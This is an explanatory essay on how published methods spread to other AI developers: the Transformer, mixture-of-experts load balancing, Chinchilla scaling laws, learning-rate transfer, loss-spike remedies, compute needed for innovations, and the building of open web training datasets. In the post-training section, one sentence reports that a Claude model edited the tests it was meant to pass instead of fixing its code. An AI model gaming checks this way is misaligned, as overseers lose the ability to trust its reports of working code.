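When a developer publishes an architecture it has used in a large model, it shares both the idea and the result of an expensive test of whether the idea works at that scale.

### The Transformer

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a passage one token at a time and keep what they have read in a memory of fixed size:

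hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ is the network's memory after reading it. The network can't compute the memory for token 2,048 until it has finished token 2,047. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that more parallel hardware therefore doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps, and training time grows with the length of the passage.

The Transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, does not have to process tokens one after another. The computation for each token uses the earlier tokens directly, so a chip can process a whole passage at once within each layer. The layers still have to run in order, but GPT-3 has only 96 of them, while its passages have 2,048 tokens. This advantage applies only to training, where the text already exists.

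The drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage length. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes about n² × d operations per layer and a recurrent network takes about n × d², so attention needs fewer operations when n is smaller than d. With GPT-3's 2,048 tokens and 12,288 numbers per token, it needs a sixth as many.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems by about two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The two strongest of those systems, each combining several models, used three and eight times as much compute.

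Several later experiments suggest that this advantage grows with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, the most common recurrent networks. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones, where a fixed-size memory has more to hold. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found that LSTMs were better at small sizes in speech processing, but that Transformers improved faster. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.167 for LSTMs and C^−0.197 for Transformers, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer that gets ten times the compute, an LSTM therefore needs:

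10^(0.197 / 0.167) ≈ 15 times as much

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on text, with models of up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers also removed four later improvements from their Transformer, including its activation function and position encoding. This reduced efficiency by about the same factor in small and large models.

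Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimate that even an early Transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM at that scale. That number is much less certain than the direction of the trend. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap.

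### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary Transformer, more parameters mean more arithmetic for every token. A mixture of experts weakens this link. It replaces the large matrix multiplications that follow attention with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and adds a router that chooses among them. Each token goes through four steps:

1. The router compares the token's vector u with a learned vector for each expert and gives the expert a score.
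2. It selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer weights their outputs by the scores and adds them to u.

*Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) gives the result as:

h = u + Σ gⱼ × FFNⱼ(u)

FFNⱼ is the calculation that expert j performs, and gⱼ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't select. DeepSeek-V3 does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all its parameters for every token would take, but a model that used them all would predict better. Based on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues put the saving in training compute at only about twofold compared with an ordinary model of equal quality.

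The router tends to overuse some experts, because an expert that receives more tokens early on learns more, and the router then sends it still more. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes two harmful effects. In routing collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens and the others learn little. In computational imbalance, the chips that hold the most heavily used experts take longer to finish, and the other chips sit idle until they do.

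*Switch Transformers* (2021), a Google paper, limits how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 8,192 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 1,280 tokens, and any excess tokens skip the expert step. A larger factor drops fewer tokens but reserves more memory and computation. Google also added a penalty to the training error:

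penalty = α × n × Σ fⱼ × Pⱼ

In the expression n × Σ fⱼ × Pⱼ, n is the number of experts, fⱼ is the share of tokens that expert j receives, and Pⱼ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and a perfectly even load, the expression equals 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, it equals 4. The penalty strength α has to be large enough to keep the load even but small enough not to interfere with learning to predict text. Google tried values from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

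Even a well-chosen penalty can pull the router away from the expert that would predict best. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) replaces the penalty with a bias for each expert, which adds nothing to the error that the model learns from. The router adds this bias to the expert's score only when selecting experts. After every batch, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.55 for a token, and the first has a bias of −0.10 because it is overloaded. The first expert's score drops to 0.50 for selection, so the router selects the second and weights its output using its original score of 0.55.

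"Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts" reports tests of this method on models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The method balanced the load more evenly than the penalty did and gave better predictions. Four months later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used the method in a model more than 200 times as large, along with a very weak penalty against imbalance within a single passage. Later developers could learn from the two papers how the method works and that it holds up in a very large model.

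Newer proposals have not yet passed a test like that. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) compares its method with both the penalty and the bias, but the largest model in its scaling tests uses 986 million parameters per token, about a thirty-eighth as many as DeepSeek-V3. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) is motivated by the same conflict between even loads and specialised experts. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) removes the router but still uses balancing penalties, which it describes as standard practice.

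### Scaling laws

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the best split by training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The error fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute, and doubling the parameters reduced it by about 5%. A model's shape had little effect on the error. One with six wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers, so later developers had less need to search for the best shape.

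Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute, while the best amount of data grows only in proportion to C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model about 155 times as large on about 6.5 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

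Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was to fit the error formula that Cottier later applied to GPT-3. Its general form is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having only N parameters and the third the cost of seeing only D tokens. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a model that is 1% larger has to make do with 1% less text. The best split is where the gain from one exactly offsets the loss from the other:

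α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The two exponents were similar, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. A developer with a thousand times the compute should increase each about 32-fold.

The earlier advice was itself a small-scale result that didn't hold up. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of how much training text they were evaluating. A model does best if its learning rate falls to a low value just as training ends, so their measurements partway through a run underestimated how well a model could do with less text. Most of their models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that training every model on the same number of tokens similarly skewed an influential study, which found that mixtures of experts help less as models grow.

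DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much compute as Gopher had taken. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. DeepMind also changed the update procedure and slightly modified how the model divides text into tokens, which may account for some of the difference. But Chinchilla also beat Gopher on 58 of 62 tasks in another large collection, and few other single changes could explain such a broad improvement.

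The formula itself contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted it again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

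For Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply an optimal model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants imply 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind trained. The main recommendation, about 20 tokens per parameter, also agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found nearly the same ratio with a public dataset. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that only the claimed precision was wrong. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the fitting method as widely used.

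### What Chinchilla saved, and why developers now ignore its ratio

The correction also changes the estimate of how much compute GPT-3 wasted. Cottier used the original constants and found that a third of the compute would have been enough for the same predicted error. With the corrected constants, the most compute-efficient way to reach that error is to train a model with 41 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens. This takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 60% of what OpenAI used. The larger models of the time wasted more. Megatron-Turing NLG, trained on only 270 billion tokens, used about three times as much compute as necessary.

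Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size brought a 3.7-fold gain for a typical notable model of 2023. They assume that everyone had followed Kaplan's recommendation exactly, and they acknowledge that for many models nobody outside the developer knows what ratio was used. Whatever the exact saving, a later developer got it by reading one paper. It also got a smaller model, which needs less memory and is cheaper to run, since Chinchilla does a quarter of Gopher's arithmetic for each token it writes.

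Developers have since moved well past 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |

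(The figures for Llama and OLMo come from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).) *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model with 186 billion parameters could match Llama 3 70B's error with 42% less training compute, but it would do 2.7 times as much arithmetic for every token. Once customers have used about 11 trillion tokens, which a popular service can reach quickly, the compute Llama 3 70B saves in use makes up for its extra training.

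This is a rough estimate, because DeepMind tested its formula only up to about 100 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) makes a similar calculation for a developer that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. That developer could cut its total compute by 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. The constants have since been corrected, so the exact reduction would now differ. The paper also reports experiments with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond DeepMind's range.

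### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Developers can use scaling laws to choose a model's size, but not its learning rate. Testing several learning rates at full size would multiply the compute needed, and the best rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. DeepMind used a maximum learning rate of 0.0001 for Chinchilla and 0.00004 for Gopher, whose layers are twice as wide.

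Width matters because of how models add things up. With Adam, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at every update, however large its gradient is. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n products, and the updates to its parameters tend to push the sum in the same direction. Its output therefore changes by roughly:

n × η × (typical input)

If a developer doubles the width and keeps η, the output changes twice as much with every update, and training may become unstable.

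Maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI developed, divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. The best learning rate before this division then stays nearly the same at every width. A developer can therefore find the best rate for the hidden layers at a width of 256 and use a thirty-second of it in a model 8,192 wide. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final run, and the larger model outperformed OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of the same size.

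The method mainly accounts for changes in width. Depth, batch size and the length of training also affect the best learning rate, and developers need other rules to adjust for them. Many find good values at several small sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did in their experiments. A later developer can also start from published settings for a model of similar size, as Meta did with GPT-3's.

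### Loss spikes

Even with good settings, a training run can have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. The error may come back down by itself, but the run can also diverge, as happened repeatedly during the training of OPT-175B.

One cause is the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a parameter's gradients have been close to zero for a long time, that average is tiny, and a sudden large gradient can produce an unusually large step. When the average covers about 1,000 updates, the first such gradient moves the parameter by about three times the learning rate, and a few more in the same direction make the steps even larger. When it covers about 20 updates, as in GPT-3's published settings, the first step is less than half the learning rate.

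Attention can also make training unstable. As queries and keys grow during training, so do the attention scores, until almost all the attention weight falls on one token. Dividing the scores by √d corrects only for their size at the start of training.

The oldest remedy for loss spikes is gradient clipping. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds a limit, often 1.0, the program scales it down to that limit. This often isn't enough for large models. Google clipped gradients when it trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, but its 2022 report still describes about 20 spikes. Each time, the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 updates before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. The same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint, so the spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of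 the model, not from the text alone. This is one reason small tests don't reveal them.

Normalising queries and keys limits how large attention scores can grow. The model rescales each query and key to a standard length before multiplying them, so a score can exceed a certain size only if the model learns a larger scale. Google researchers adopted this in 2023 for an image model with 22 billion parameters, after training had diverged at around 8 billion parameters.

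The Chinese company Moonshot AI needed a different solution for Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters. It used a newer update procedure called Muon, which learns more from each token but made attention scores grow faster. In a test on a smaller model, they passed 1,000. Normalising the keys didn't suit K2's attention, which, like DeepSeek's, stores a compressed version and avoids computing the full keys when it writes. Moonshot's 2025 report describes a method that limits the parameters instead. After each update, the program finds the largest score S that each attention head has produced. If S exceeds 100, it multiplies the matrices that produce the queries and the keys by:

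√(100 / S)

If S is 400, both shrink by half, and the score falls to 100. The compressed design requires a slightly more complicated version. Moonshot reports that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and that after about a third of the run the scores stayed below the limit without intervention. This is the company's own account, but the company also released the finished model, and the remedy takes only a few lines of code.

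DeepSeek published a similar fix on the last day of 2025. ByteDance researchers had proposed splitting the main path through a Transformer into several parallel streams, with learned matrices that mix them at every layer. This improved small models, but training became unstable in DeepSeek's tests with 27 billion parameters. The effects of the matrices multiply, so a signal that grows by 10% in each of 60 layers ends up about 300 times as large. DeepSeek's *mHC* paper restricts the matrices so that every row and column adds up to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so the signal stays about the same size across any number of layers. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer.

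### How much compute it takes to invent something

If finding out what works requires large models, only frontier developers may have been able to invent the methods they use. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) checked this for 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using each innovation's original paper to estimate how much compute the experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

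| Innovation | Year | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Compared with training GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1/8,000 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/3,300 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1/500 |
| Expert balancing without an extra loss | 2024 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1/110 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1/3 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 times |

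About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and a few updates are enough to check them. Some of these nine still needed many chips. For example, Nvidia's work on combining three kinds of parallelism used hardware equivalent to about 1,500 A100s.

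Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments probably couldn't slow algorithmic progress much by limiting compute alone. By the same reasoning, American export controls are unlikely to stop Chinese researchers from finding better algorithms. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If this continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as training GPT-3.

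These figures leave out much of the compute used to develop these methods. Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, not failed attempts or later full-size tests. The Chinchilla entry can't include the Chinchilla model, which took more than five times as much compute as the whole entry. The list also contains only ideas that two successful developers adopted. Suppose that one in ten promising ideas still works in a large model, and that each large test takes 10²² FLOP. Finding one that works would then take 10²³ FLOP of testing, even if coming up with it took almost no compute. A developer who reads about that idea in a technical report doesn't have to run any of those tests.

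### Who gains most from publication?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress has mainly helped developers with a lot of compute. They estimate that methods from 2012 to 2023 reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3,360 in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but by only about 20 in a run of 10¹⁶. Most of the difference comes from the Transformer. Together with Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters, it accounts for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they tested had small effects that partly overlapped. Combining all the tested improvements, including the Transformer, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

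If this is right, publishing the Transformer did far more for Google's rivals than for a student with one GPU. But a small company with the data and the staff can now afford enough computing to get the whole 3,360-fold gain. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers would perform the required 1.3 × 10²² operations in about 9,100 hours, which would cost around $27,000 at $3 an hour.

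The gain is also a poor measure of the gap between a leader and a follower that both already use Transformers. In a projection by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gets 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same date. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because LSTMs fall further behind Transformers. For a follower today, it matters more whether the next important method works only at a scale the follower can't afford.

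Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may harm small models and help only large ones. A researcher with eight GPUs would discard such a method, so the best-equipped developers have a clearer advantage in finding it. Once one of them publishes it, others can adopt it at whatever scale they can reach. The advantage lasts longer if the developer keeps the result private.

Scale-dependent algorithms are unlikely to explain all recent progress. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is probably easier to explain by better data than by such algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of data in their experiments. They cite Li and colleagues (2024), who claim a tenfold gain in training efficiency for their own web dataset but found that most older datasets were within a factor of three of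 one another.

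## Who can build a training dataset of trillions of words?

The raw material for a web dataset is free. Common Crawl, the public archive that OpenAI used for GPT-3, holds over 300 billion web pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Turning those pages into good training text is harder, because a developer has to discard most of them, and filtering methods that seem reasonable can make the model worse.

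Two projects from June 2024 provide much of the public evidence on what works. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. To compare two versions of the data, the company trained otherwise identical models with 1.71 billion parameters, usually on 28 billion tokens. It trained over 70 models in about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments that used a fixed training recipe for each model size. Its main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

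### From web pages to filtered text

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl has crawled the web since 2007, so most developers don't have to run their own crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic do run their own, which takes considerable resources and expertise. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how many pages remained after each step when the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built the dataset for its Olmo 3 models:

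| Step | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Language detection and filtering by rules | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Before any of this, the developer has to extract the text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but they contain many menus and other boilerplate. Li and colleagues compared these files with the output of two free extraction programs by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. The models trained on the ready-made files had a CORE score of 20.7, and those trained on the programs' output scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose the program with the slightly lower score because it ran eight times as fast.

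Next, a small classifier estimates each page's language. FineWeb includes only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. A developer that skips this step uses compute on languages it doesn't intend to serve, and later rules about words and punctuation may filter those pages incorrectly. One filter may not be enough. Ettinger and colleagues needed a second when they processed academic PDFs, because the first had missed some foreign-language documents.

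Rules then remove spam, adult sites and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A rule can improve a dataset but delete too much of it. C4, an early Google dataset, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule helped more than any other single C4 rule, but it deleted about 30% of the tokens. C4's other rules together helped more than the punctuation rule and deleted only about 7%. Penedo and colleagues then tested 16 rules of their own and kept three, one of which drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules deleted 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

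Rules can't separate good explanations from dull ones, so developers also train classifiers to score quality. Li and colleagues got the best results from a very simple classifier that scores a page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish random web pages from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, then kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. In the smaller models, this raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2. Filtering pages by asking a language model whether each one was useful raised it only to 28.6.

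The choice of examples of good text made a large difference. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, scored 41.0 on CORE when the examples were Reddit posts and instruction data, and 37.5 when the examples were similar to those OpenAI chose for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit).

Hugging Face used a different classifier to select a subset called FineWeb-Edu. It had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the grades. Applying this classifier to all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours, which would cost $12,000 at $2 an hour, and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on 350 billion tokens of the subset scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for ordinary FineWeb. The subset also covers a narrower range of text, because the classifier favoured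 education and history over business, entertainment and travel.

Filtering may help less when a developer has plenty of compute but little new text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on an unfiltered collection than on a version produced by any of five filters, but only after many passes over the same data. The largest collection had 10 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for trillions. Still, a frontier developer that has used up the best web text could face a similar choice between repeating filtered text and training on unfiltered text.

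### Removing near-duplicates

Websites copy one another, and Common Crawl saves many pages again and again. Training on the copies wastes compute and makes a model more likely to memorise them. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies by comparing every pair of the 12.8 billion pages left in Olmo 3's dataset would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. MinHash avoids this by giving each page a short fingerprint.

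Take two pages, each with a single sentence:

- Our shop in Leeds opens at nine every day
- Our shop in York opens at nine every day

Each sentence contains eight pairs of neighbouring words. The two sentences share six pairs and have ten distinct pairs in total, so their similarity is 6/10, or 0.6. A hash function turns every pair into a number that looks random, and the program records only the smallest number for each page. Each of the ten pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that pair is one of the six shared ones, both pages record the same number, and otherwise they don't, so the chance of a match is 0.6, the same as the similarity.

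FineWeb's version uses runs of five words and 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the probability is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages have a 5% chance of having a matching group if their similarity is 0.5, a 77% chance if it is 0.75 and a chance of over 99.9% if it is 0.9. The program only has to look for pages with a matching group, which is much faster than comparing all pairs.

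Removing more duplicates isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues first worked from the newest of 96 snapshots to the oldest, deleting anything that a newer one also contained. This left 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 350 billion of them did little better than one trained with all the duplicates. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had deleted from it, and the model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept text included more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages tend to stay online and so appear in later snapshots too. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models.

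Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots, then put some repetition back. They divided the pages by topic and quality and used the best ones up to seven times.

### Test questions and the final mix

Web text and ready-made question sets can contain the tests that developers use to measure their models. If a developer leaves these in, it may mistake memorised answers for ability and choose its data on that basis. Removing them does not always lower scores. Li and colleagues searched their web pages for MMLU questions and deleted the matching questions and answer options. A model trained on the cleaned pages scored 52.7%, slightly above the 51.8% scored before the deletion. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets in existing datasets considered for the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining. Removing them lowered the scores on some reading and mathematics tests but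 not on others. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model did better without the leaked questions, perhaps because their format differed from the test's.

The last decision is how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mix of 3 billion tokens, then fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict the best mix. They trained about five models for each source or topic. For 24 topics, that is about 120 models. Training them takes 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in about two days.

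A poor mix of data can make a model much worse at some tasks. Near the end of pretraining, the team tried leaving out mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The average mathematics score fell to 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the final mix, while scores on general questions hardly changed.

### How the recipes became public

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper briefly described how the company filtered its training data and removed duplicates, but OpenAI didn't release the data. EleutherAI, the group that tried to reproduce GPT-3, responded with The Pile, which combined one Common Crawl snapshot with many other sources. It held about 340 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3 saw in training. The Pile later went offline, and its replacement, the Common Pile, has 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text.

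*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used models trained only on carefully filtered web text to challenge the view, held by many developers at the time, that training data also needed books, Wikipedia and other selected sources. Li and colleagues later found some support for the claim that web text was enough. RefinedWeb gave the best CORE score, 36.9, of the four older datasets they compared, although two of the others included selected sources. Adding such sources to RefinedWeb still raised its score by 1.4 points in smaller models, but adding them to Li and colleagues' own, more strictly filtered web data lowered the score by 1.2. Web text alone can therefore be enough for general language if it is well filtered, though Li and colleagues still added code and mathematics for their largest model.

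Outsiders also often couldn't reproduce early public datasets. The Allen Institute released its first large dataset, Dolma, with the tools used to make it (*OLMo*, 2024). FineWeb also came with its code and test models. DataComp-LM went further by publishing 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text, so that anyone could test a filter on the same material. Its smallest experiment takes 26 H100-hours (about $50), compared with 3,700 H100-hours for an experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the two sizes rank datasets similarly (a correlation of 0.84).

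Training on Li and colleagues' dataset can save compute. Their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. In a direct comparison, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 51% on MMLU when trained on 280 billion tokens of Li and colleagues' data, and 37% when trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu.

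Later teams have reused both the data and the methods. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb instead of raw web pages, and *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts the pipeline to other languages. FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). That paper also used Hugging Face's software to produce another 200 billion tokens from a Common Crawl snapshot. *UltraX* (2026) draws on five public web datasets. The largest has about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, though much of the text needs further filtering.

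### How far Olmo 3 got

Olmo 3 is a good test of what a developer can do with public methods. The Allen Institute released the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions of its models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. Training that model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes salaries and most of the experiments behind the recipe, which the team developed on smaller models. The paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors.

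After another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, the result, Olmo 3.1 Think, came close to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size from Alibaba:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

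Ettinger and colleagues say they used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba. Better web data can't explain the whole reduction, because their training data also includes text written by other developers' models, including OpenAI's. Epoch AI therefore treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what the model-written text contributed.

Public data doesn't guarantee a good model. Before post-training, Olmo 3 averaged 62 on a group of mathematics tests, while two other fully open models, Marin 32B and Apertus 70B, scored 49 and 40. To choose Olmo 3's mathematics data, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 datasets in 80 short training runs and kept five, which other developers can now use as a starting point.

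The comparison with Qwen is also weak evidence about the frontier, because Olmo 3's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only three and a half times as much as GPT-3's. Newer open projects are of similar or smaller size. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a team using AMD chips describes a fully open model with 16 billion parameters, of which each token uses 2.8 billion. The team claims that it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of parameters per token.

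### What developers keep private

Even developers that release their weights often withhold their pretraining data. Li and colleagues note that the documentation for the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models describes this data only coarsely, if at all. Some of the private text is licensed. In 2023, for example, the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI train on its articles. Nobody outside these companies can measure how much such text helps, because a controlled experiment would need access to it.

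The missing data probably matters more in post-training. Patel and AJ (2025) write in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the most important dataset is the record of how people use a product. A company with many customers can see which tasks they attempt and where the model fails. A newcomer can download WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, but it can't get a steady supply of its own without first attracting users.

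Reinforcement learning also needs questions of the right difficulty. If a model always succeeds or always fails, its attempts give it little to learn from. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers in one stage of training Qwen 3, but finding them took repeated tests. The questions had to be new to the model, cover many subjects and be hard but solvable. A later stage covered more than 20 subject areas, and Alibaba didn't say how many examples it used. Laboratories also pay scientists with doctorates to write questions and marking guides, often through recruiting firms such as Mercor.

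For longer tasks, a developer needs an environment, a simulated setting in which the model acts and receives a reward. This might be a code repository with tests or a computer with a web browser. The environment has to respond quickly, run many attempts at once and recover from crashes. It also has to reward only the intended behavior. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests it was supposed to pass instead of fixing its code. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that most public environments covered only single-step problems, while OpenAI had trained its o3 model on tasks that involved using tools several times.

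### Has the barrier moved to post-training?

The data barrier has mostly fallen for pretraining on English web text. A developer can download more filtered text than it can afford to train on, along with the code that produced it. The developer still needs people who can choose among datasets and test new data mixes, but many of those tests cost little compared with the final training run.

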